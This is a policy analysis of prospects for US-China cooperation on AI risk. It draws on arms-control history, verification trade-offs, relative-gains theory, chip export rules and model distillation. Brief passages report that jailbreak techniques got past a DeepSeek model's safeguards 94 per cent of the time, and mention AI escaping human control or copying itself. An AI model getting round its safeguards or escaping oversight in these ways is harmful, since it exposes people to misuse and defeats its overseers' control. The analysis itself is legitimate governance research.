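### What both governments fear

The models treat disaster as equally bad for both sides. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents to find out how similarly the two countries see the dangers. They collected the texts in April 2024, read them line by line in the original languages, and marked 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed. They left out international declarations to capture what each country told its own people. Two researchers then separately judged how much the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

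| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
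| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and compute; liability; trial schemes |

The agreement was strongest on product safety, where governments need each other least, and only moderate on dangers that could threaten a country. American documents covered how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, while a Chinese testing body put hazardous chemicals under "content security", the same heading as gambling and pornography. American texts also discussed the risk of systems escaping human control far more often than Chinese texts did.

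The study has also aged, because its American side relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how consistently different readers would have marked the same passages.

China's list of AI dangers has since moved closer to the American one. Knight and Singer (2026), in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite a Chinese safety framework from September 2025 that covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as AI that copies itself beyond human control. They add that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for severe risks and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. In June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme that would give the US government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release. *The U.S.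 And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a *Forbes* essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), treats that order as part of a wider convergence.

The essay names cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and adds large-scale persuasion and manipulation. It overstates the agreement by saying that "nobody disputes" these four risks. The essay itself calls loss of control the most debated, and Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese concern about AI persuasion as a dangerous capability. States also carry out cyberattacks themselves, so they want to stop criminals from using AI for such attacks more than they want to stop their own agencies.

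Cooperation on a narrower set of risks has support in both countries. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) considers misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. American and Chinese participants in a long-running Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) co-wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Another CISS essay adds the risk that, in a crisis, one government may mistake a malfunction of the other's AI for a deliberate attack. An incident channel could clear up such a mistake.

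Knight and Singer propose that the two countries address these dangers by sharing how they look for risks, but not what they find. For tests of whether AI helps people make a dangerous compound, they could discuss how to work safely and which harmless substances could stand in for deadly ones, without revealing how their experts got the model to help. They could also compare filters that block dangerous answers, but not methods that depend on a model's inner workings.

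The Brookings commentary is more cautious about bargaining and opposes treating the talks as an exchange of concessions. It instead adopts what Matt Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel" in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each government takes the precautions it thinks are right, and the two share what they have learned. The commentary sees the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as an example of this approach, since the governments negotiated only when and how to make it.

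In terms of the earlier example, parallel safety covers only the cases in which each country benefits from restraint whatever its rival does. Nobody has an incentive to cheat in those cases, so the agreement needs no punishment. There may be fewer of them than it seems, because a precaution against terrorists can depend on the rival's conduct even though neither government wants the terrorists to succeed. Kyle Chan, interviewed with Hass, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers use the least restricted model from either country. Knight and Singer cite American government research which found that common tricks for getting around safeguards worked 94 per cent of the time on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 8 per cent of the time on comparable American models. The DeepSeek model is an older one, but anyone could download it, so a terrorist blocked by an American system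 had an alternative. Chan therefore wants common, non-binding safety guidelines.

### Drexler's case for a larger prize

The arguments so far concern how rivals can avoid a loss. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI also increases what they can gain together. He values mutual cooperation at 95 for each side, and successful domination at 100 for the winner and −100 for the loser. A race in which both seek domination could end anywhere between those extremes.

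The winner's extra 5 is small because Drexler expects AI to produce so much wealth that taking the rival's share would hardly matter. He also expects security to stop being scarce, because very capable AI could design and build huge numbers of defensive weapons, as well as verification systems that show what each side has while protecting legitimate secrets. In Jervis's terms, defenders would have the advantage and states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so each state could be safe without making its rival less safe.

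On these figures, cheating still yields more than cooperating in a single round, 100 against 95. But if an uncertain race is worth 0 on average, a government that expects its rival to cooperate should try to seize power only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of success. Under the threat of permanent retaliation described earlier, cooperation can last if each government values the next round at least one twentieth as much as the present one. Drexler admits that the gap of 5 may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or "reclaiming sacred national soil". For a Chinese leader thinking about Taiwan, or any government that cares about gaining more than its rival, that gap may be far too small.

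Drexler thinks states overlook this option because they assume such defences are impossible. Military institutions organised around winning, and the fear of betrayal, are also obstacles. He therefore proposes that whichever side sees the opportunity first should press the other to accept it, mainly by warning of what an uncontrolled race would bring. He expects weapons makers to accept this more readily than ordinary disarmament, since they would have defensive systems to build.

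The main objection is that the argument relies on defences that nobody has built and that states might not be able to trust. Drexler writes that well-placed AI "can thwart anything", but an attacker would have advanced AI too. Fearon, who was not responding to Drexler, doubts that AI could provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack, for much the same reasons that he doubts it could enable a perfect first strike. If he is right, a decisive lead is less likely, which helps cooperation, but there is also less reason to share Drexler's hope of something better than mutual vulnerability.

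A working defence could be dangerous while only one side had it. A missile shield also protects a country that has fired first, so its rival's deterrent would lose value. Brundage warns that a state in that position might feel it had to strike before it was too late. To avoid this, the two powers would have to build their shields at roughly the same pace, and let each other check, while both were still vulnerable.

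## What does the history of arms control between rivals show?

Even enemies can gain from limiting their weapons, but for most of history states have armed without agreed limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this mainly to the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is complying may also reveal enough to help a rival defeat it.

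### The trouble with inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by arming, imposing sanctions or going to war. Both would do better under a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and gets concessions in return. For the deal to last, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth trying. But whatever else they learn must not give their own government such an advantage that it would rather attack or win an arms race than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

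Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspections deter cheating only if they would catch it at least 60 per cent of the time. If the inspected state can safely allow enough access for inspectors to catch it 80 per cent of the time, both sides can accept any detection rate between 60 and 80 per cent. If it can allow no more than a 40 per cent rate without revealing the gaps in its air defences, no rate is acceptable to both sides and they arm. The problem disappears when a state can detect enough cheating without inspections, using spies or satellites.

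A deal needs more inspection when a cheater could gain more. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when nobody is supposed to have any. Limits are also harder to check when the banned item is small, quick to make or similar to something civilians use.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspectors could learn about cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, even if the cheater could arm quickly and its victim could respond only slowly, because the victim would hear of the breach at once and be no worse off than in an open arms race. But their model assumes that a state can't make much progress in a single step before its rival reacts, which may not be true of AI.

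Their starkest example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

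Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Only inspectors could have told whether a factory was making airliners or bombers. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how few supplies its forces had. If France had seen what a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

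Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases, Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in major arms races, but the figure does not show that it caused 40 per cent of arming. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both governments have to be open to a deal before the method of inspection matters.

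### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and send inspectors to look for secret plants. His plan drew on a US government report that had left out enforcement. Baruch added penalties and insisted that no country could use its UN veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

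Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, banning atomic weapons first and establishing controls afterwards. On 31 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them, and the US Department of Energy considers the plan dead by early 1947.

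Each plan would have left one side insecure during the transition. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans still had bombs, and even once those were gone, only the Americans would have known how to make more. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The order of the steps was therefore as hard to settle as the final arrangement.

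A better sequence might not have saved the plan, though. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that any one of several causes, including conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust, would have been enough to defeat the plan. They still find it remarkable that influential Americans seriously considered giving up a monopoly, although support was fragile and some of it cynical.

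### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The agreement limited no weapons, so the two sides only had to check that the line worked, and operators tested it every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area only to help the ship. Without that message, the Soviet leaders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

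The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour by Soviet and American warships, which had been shadowing and sometimes hitting each other, and whose crews aimed guns at each other for practice. The agreement banned mock attacks, required ships to signal their intentions and committed the two navies to regular meetings to discuss complaints. It needed no inspectors because the crew of the affected ship could see a breach for themselves.

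The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union outlasted the Soviet Union. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and naval officers handled complaints without turning each one into a diplomatic dispute. The negotiators also left out terms that either side would have found too restrictive. The American navy refused a fixed minimum distance between ships because it would have made the Soviet fleet harder to watch, and the rules did not cover submerged submarines.

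Both agreements worked as confidence-building measures because the two governments used them when relations were bad. China and the United States have held similar talks on safety at sea since 1998, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024. An AI incident channel would have little value if either government treated it as a favour it could withdraw during a dispute.

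### The missile treaties, from SALT to INF

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on each side, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they couldn't let Soviet inspectors into American factories either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) therefore produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers, which each side checked with its own satellites.

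The SALT I negotiators limited missile launchers because satellites could see them. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limit. A cap on AI chips could have the same weakness if developers found ways to do more with each chip.

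The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles until the United States left it in 2002. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that the Nixon administration negotiated the treaty for several purposes at once, including advantage over the Soviet Union. A government may thus propose the limits that hurt its rival most, and the rival has good reason to suspect this.

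The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. These missiles were small and travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could lose track of them. The Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded a tour of a Kellogg's cereal factory.

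A Soviet factory was making a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one and came in a similar canister. The Americans stationed inspectors at the gate with an X-ray device that measured only part of each missile, enough to tell the two types apart without revealing how the permitted one worked. Coe and Vaynman note that everyone understood the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both governments considered the risk of getting caught high enough to deter cheating.

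Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership had also changed its mind about inspections, having concluded that Soviet generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would embarrass the generals but not help the Americans win a war. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has since argued more broadly that the uncertainty created by domestic political change can open the way to arms control.

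Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended ten years later. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2024) describes arms control as visibly deteriorating even before the war in Ukraine. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. A two-party limit on AI could likewise come under pressure if another country caught up.

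The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sceptical American think tank, makes the common criticism that Washington tends to avoid confronting violations to protect negotiations. The five years between accusation and withdrawal support this view, but an earlier case counts against it. After American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar in 1983, Washington kept pressing Moscow until it admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Detecting a violation early helps only if the government that detects it is ready to act.

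### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, and does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

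The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its secret biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, an officially civilian research organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States suspected a weapons accident early on but had no right to inspect the site.

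Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol after years of negotiation. It argued that inspections could expose its defences against biological attack and the trade secrets of its drug companies, the kind of objection Coe and Vaynman would expect. It also doubted that inspections would catch a determined cheat.

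The convention strengthened the taboo against biological weapons, so states that want them have to hide them, and it gives other states a basis for complaint. But most governments saw little military use for these weapons, and President Richard Nixon had already renounced them in 1969. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

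### The 2015 understanding on cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. The understanding did not cover spying on governments, although hackers had just stolen the personnel records of millions of American officials. The two countries also agreed to regular talks and a hotline on cybercrime, but not to inspections, so American intelligence agencies and private security companies would have to spot violations themselves.

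Chinese hacking of foreign companies did fall. The American security company FireEye followed 72 groups it believed were based in China, and counted about 60 compromised networks in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Some former American officials see this as proof that a clear rule, backed by the threat of sanctions, can change Beijing's behaviour. Obama's administration had prepared the sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

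FireEye's own figures weaken that explanation, since the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their announcement. At that time, Xi was tightening control over the army, whose hackers had been stealing secrets on the side, and the United States had just indicted five Chinese officers. A third possibility is that hacking fell less than it seemed to. China may have moved the work from the army to its civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were better at hiding, and security companies could count only the intrusions they detected.

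By late 2018 a senior official at America's National Security Agency had said publicly that China had broken the understanding, and prosecutors had charged two more Chinese hackers. China denied the accusations. The two countries were by then fighting a trade war, so China had less reason to please America. Most plausibly, the understanding reinforced a decline already under way, for as long as China valued good relations and feared sanctions.

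Definitions were another weakness. The understanding allowed military espionage, and if a state-owned company builds both airliners and bombers, a government can call the theft of an engine design military.

### How far the comparisons with AI go

AI shares some important feature with each of these cases, but every comparison breaks down somewhere.

| Feature of AI | Closest case | Where the comparison fails |
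|---|---|---|
| One country ahead at the start | Baruch Plan | The United States had a monopoly on the bomb; its lead in AI models is narrow |
| Risk of accidents and misread signals | Hotline and Incidents at Sea | A crew could see which ship had aimed a gun; nobody may know who sent an AI agent |
| Countable hardware | SALT I | A silo had one purpose; a chip can serve customers in the morning and train a banned model at night |
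| Overlap of civilian and military uses | Biological Weapons Convention | Armies had little use for germs; they want AI for almost everything |
| Private owners | 2015 cyber understanding | The understanding protected companies from theft; a limit on AI would restrict what they build |
| Copyable software | 2015 cyber understanding | A thief still has to turn a stolen design into a product; a copied model runs as soon as it has enough chips |
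| Fast change | SALT I | Missiles took years to build and deploy; developers can improve an AI model within months |

Governments can partly choose how much the civilian and military uses of a technology overlap. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that in the early 1960s long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. The superpowers later moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them, which also made the missiles easy to tell from space rockets. Governments could similarly set military AI apart by running it on separate networks with distinct hardware.

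### Is nuclear history a usable guide?

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that nuclear arms control offers useful lessons for verifying AI treaties. Inspectors in both fields have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, catch well-funded cheats and track items with peaceful uses across an entire country. Baker expected states to be less willing to accept burdensome inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority at the time, but he thought this might change as the dangers grew.

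Vaynman and Volpe think nuclear arms control is a misleading model for AI. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear technology is used in only a small part of the economy and the armed forces. AI is used throughout both, so they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. To check the most general models, inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for their use.

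Zaidi and Dafoe also identify differences unrelated to inspection. People had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI are still partly theoretical. A state that can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but AI has no obvious point at which further advances stop being useful. On the other hand, they consider relations between today's great powers less inherently hostile than those between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

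Coe and Vaynman remark that limits on warships should be easier to check from outside than limits on cyber weapons, because warships are large and look like nothing civilian. Frontier AI resembles both. A data centre big enough to train a leading model takes a long time to build and uses as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find it, much as spies once found battleships. The finished model is more like a cyber weapon, because it is a set of files that someone could carry out of the building.

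Nuclear history is therefore most useful for limits on training the largest AI systems. Inspectors might count chips or measure their use without reading the model, as the X-ray device at the Soviet factory gate measured missiles without opening them. The biological and cyber agreements are closer precedents for limits on how armies use AI, and their record is much worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that states could control the development of superintelligence even if they cannot fully reconcile inspection with secrecy.

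The missile treaties offer little guidance on how quickly inspectors must detect cheating on an AI agreement. Under SALT I, a cheater needed years to build enough silos to matter, so satellites had time to find them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding chips. In this model, a secret programme needs less and less time to catch up with the paused frontier, so inspectors who were quick enough when the pause began may be too slow two years later.

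## How does the contest for the technological lead limit cooperation?

Two governments can both expect to benefit from an agreement on AI and still refuse it, because each also asks how much its rival would benefit. What a state gains compared with its rival is its relative gain. In "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state values a deal at roughly

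*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* measures how much it minds the difference. Suppose a deal to share AI research is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If *k* is 1, Washington values the deal at 1 and should accept. If *k* is 2, it values the deal at −1 and should refuse, even though the deal taken by itself would leave it better off.

Grieco expected *k* to be higher between adversaries than between allies, and higher when a partner can turn its gains into military power. John Mearsheimer is more pessimistic in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994). He argues that great powers always watch the balance of power, because no government can be sure what another intends, and that they cooperate only where that balance allows it.

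How much a government should worry about a rival's advantage depends on what the rival could do with it. Suppose the research deal also makes it more likely that China gains a lead nobody can counter. If Washington puts the loss from that at 100, a rise of three percentage points in its probability cancels the deal's gain of 3. If China could use a lead only to win customers, a loss of 10, the probability would have to rise by 30 points. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states should worry about relative gains when a rival could use them in war, and much less when war would be too destructive to be worth starting. So if James Fearon is right that an AI lead would not cancel nuclear deterrence, both governments worry more than they need to.

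Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern over relative gains limits cooperation most when there are only two states. When there are many, a state that refuses a deal falls behind all those that accept it. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case.

Relative gains matter less when both powers face the same accident or the same terrorist. If a warning about a runaway program protects each country equally, *V* and *W* are equal, the second term is zero, and even a very suspicious government should accept. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a political version of this argument in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They hope that talks about shared risks could turn the two countries from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers".

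Few cooperative measures improve safety without also affecting the rivalry. Advice on defending software, for example, also helps attackers. A limit on development would protect both countries from an accident, but it would also keep whichever country was ahead in the lead for as long as it lasted. Shared danger is therefore a good argument for incident warnings but a weaker one for limits on what each side may build.

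### American limits on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules, partly to stop Nvidia and others from designing chips that fell just below the limits, according to *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in Business Standard.

Trump loosened US controls on chip exports to China in late 2025 by agreeing to sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best. The Commerce Department decides on each sale separately. From December 2025 to May 2026, it approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to Chinese companies. But Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain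 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Beijing was partly responsible, because Chinese companies also need its permission to import the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

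Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October before halting the sales. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, citing Reuters. Bessent attributed the low sales to a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies trying to build their own chips, AsiaOne reports.

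A Chinese company could rent time on chips in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia instead of buying them. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier official guidance that this was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a Chinese company. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries on an American list.

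National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The threshold equals about 750 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so the rule covers projects well below the current frontier.

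The rule also covers chips already in place. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres with Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Renting chips for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers and social media users see next, still requires no licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, with an exception for approved companies.

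It is still unclear how much the rule will slow Chinese developers. Officials will judge applications case by case, so they could refuse nearly all of them or grant many. The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department's earlier support for a bill to give it power over remote access suggests that it thought existing law did not go far enough.

### Access to models, and copying by distillation

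The United States also restricts access to the models themselves, and in June 2026 it suspended foreign access to some of them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, in which officials use export controls to decide which models the public may use and which are limited to approved users. One motive was the suspicion that someone in China would use American models to attack American infrastructure.

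MacCarthy reports that Beijing, too, is moving to make Chinese companies keep their most capable models closed, although these companies have usually let anyone download them. The authorities have also told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, claiming that flaws in the models allow American surveillance.

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying models by distillation. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers, without needing the strong model's files. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors to distill theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.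 The State Department has since told embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models. Chinese officials reject the accusations.

Anthropic's numbers measure how much text the accounts collected, but not how much of a Chinese model's ability came from it. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to overtake, and losing access to American models would set them back. If they use distillation as a shortcut for things they could do anyway, cutting them off will achieve little. Distillation is also hard to stop, because many Chinese researchers reach American models through intermediaries abroad.

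The dispute over distillation directly makes safety cooperation harder. An American company that suspects its Chinese users of copying its models will be slow to let Chinese safety researchers test them. Distillation may also reproduce a model's skills without its developer's safeguards, leaving both countries to deal with a capable model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

### China's countermeasures

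China's strongest response is its control over mineral supplies. Chipmakers and defence companies need gallium, and the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China also refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric cars and missiles.

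VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and the two reports above describe three steps Beijing has taken to tighten its export rules.

| Introduced | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths | In force |
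| October 2025 | Adds five rare earths and some processing technology; covers foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China took the first step in response to an expansion of American chip controls. In the third, it copied Washington's long-standing claim of authority over foreign products that contain American technology. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that even with the ban suspended, China's general licensing rules remain in place, as does its prohibition on sales for American military use.

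After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry complained that the United States had departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", but did not say which part. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion", Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports. A week later Beijing still extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The extension gave up nothing permanent, because Beijing can restore the ban within weeks of the Miami summit.

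### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put Chinese developers months behind in models and years behind in chips. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about eight months behind. Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March.

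The Stanford figure looks much smaller partly because it comes from a ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. Two models can seem equally good in ordinary conversation but differ a lot on hard scientific or programming problems. All three estimates also predate the models both countries have released since the summer, so the gap in early December could be wider or narrower than any of them.

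Estimates of the US lead in chips come mostly from people with a stake in the answer. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official who supports the export controls, estimated that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as those of the Chinese company Huawei. He expected Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had said six months earlier that its chips were one generation behind. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind". James reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate the Chinese market, but Beijing's limits on imports contributed to this, so sales are a poor guide to the chips' quality.

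Chinese developers have kept the model gap smaller than the chip gap by renting chips abroad and writing efficient software, and perhaps by distillation. The November rule targets the rentals. If it works, the model gap should widen over the next year or two, as developers train new models with less computing power than they had planned.

### Would a wider lead help?

McGuire told a panel that the narrow gap in AI models complicates any talks, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place, and the leader could lose an advantage of a few months by sharing a few useful techniques. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he still values dialogue as a way for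 each side to understand the risks.

His argument fits the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes more risks. It also implies that catching up would not make China easier to deal with, since two equal rivals would each still hope to win.

Supporters of export controls conclude that Washington should widen its lead over China. Controls could give it something to trade, such as export licences in return for Chinese commitments on testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that denying China chips would also give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Bessent sees the lead itself as a defence against dangerous Chinese AI.

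The trade truce of late 2025 shows that this kind of leverage exists, but also that China has plenty of it. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended its October rare-earth controls. Each government got relief from the other's newest restriction, but neither obtained a limit on AI.

Washington would have to offer to relax the November rule to trade it for something better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule only as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls, and mentions nothing that China could do to have it lifted. Washington's leverage may also fade, because an offer of American chips will be worth little once Chinese companies can make enough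 good ones. By restricting imports of the H200, Beijing has accepted less computing power now to depend less on a supplier that Washington controls.

The argument about time also has a gap, because a longer lead lets American developers slow down but nothing makes them do so. They compete with one another as well as with China, and a company a year ahead of every Chinese developer may be only weeks ahead of another American one.

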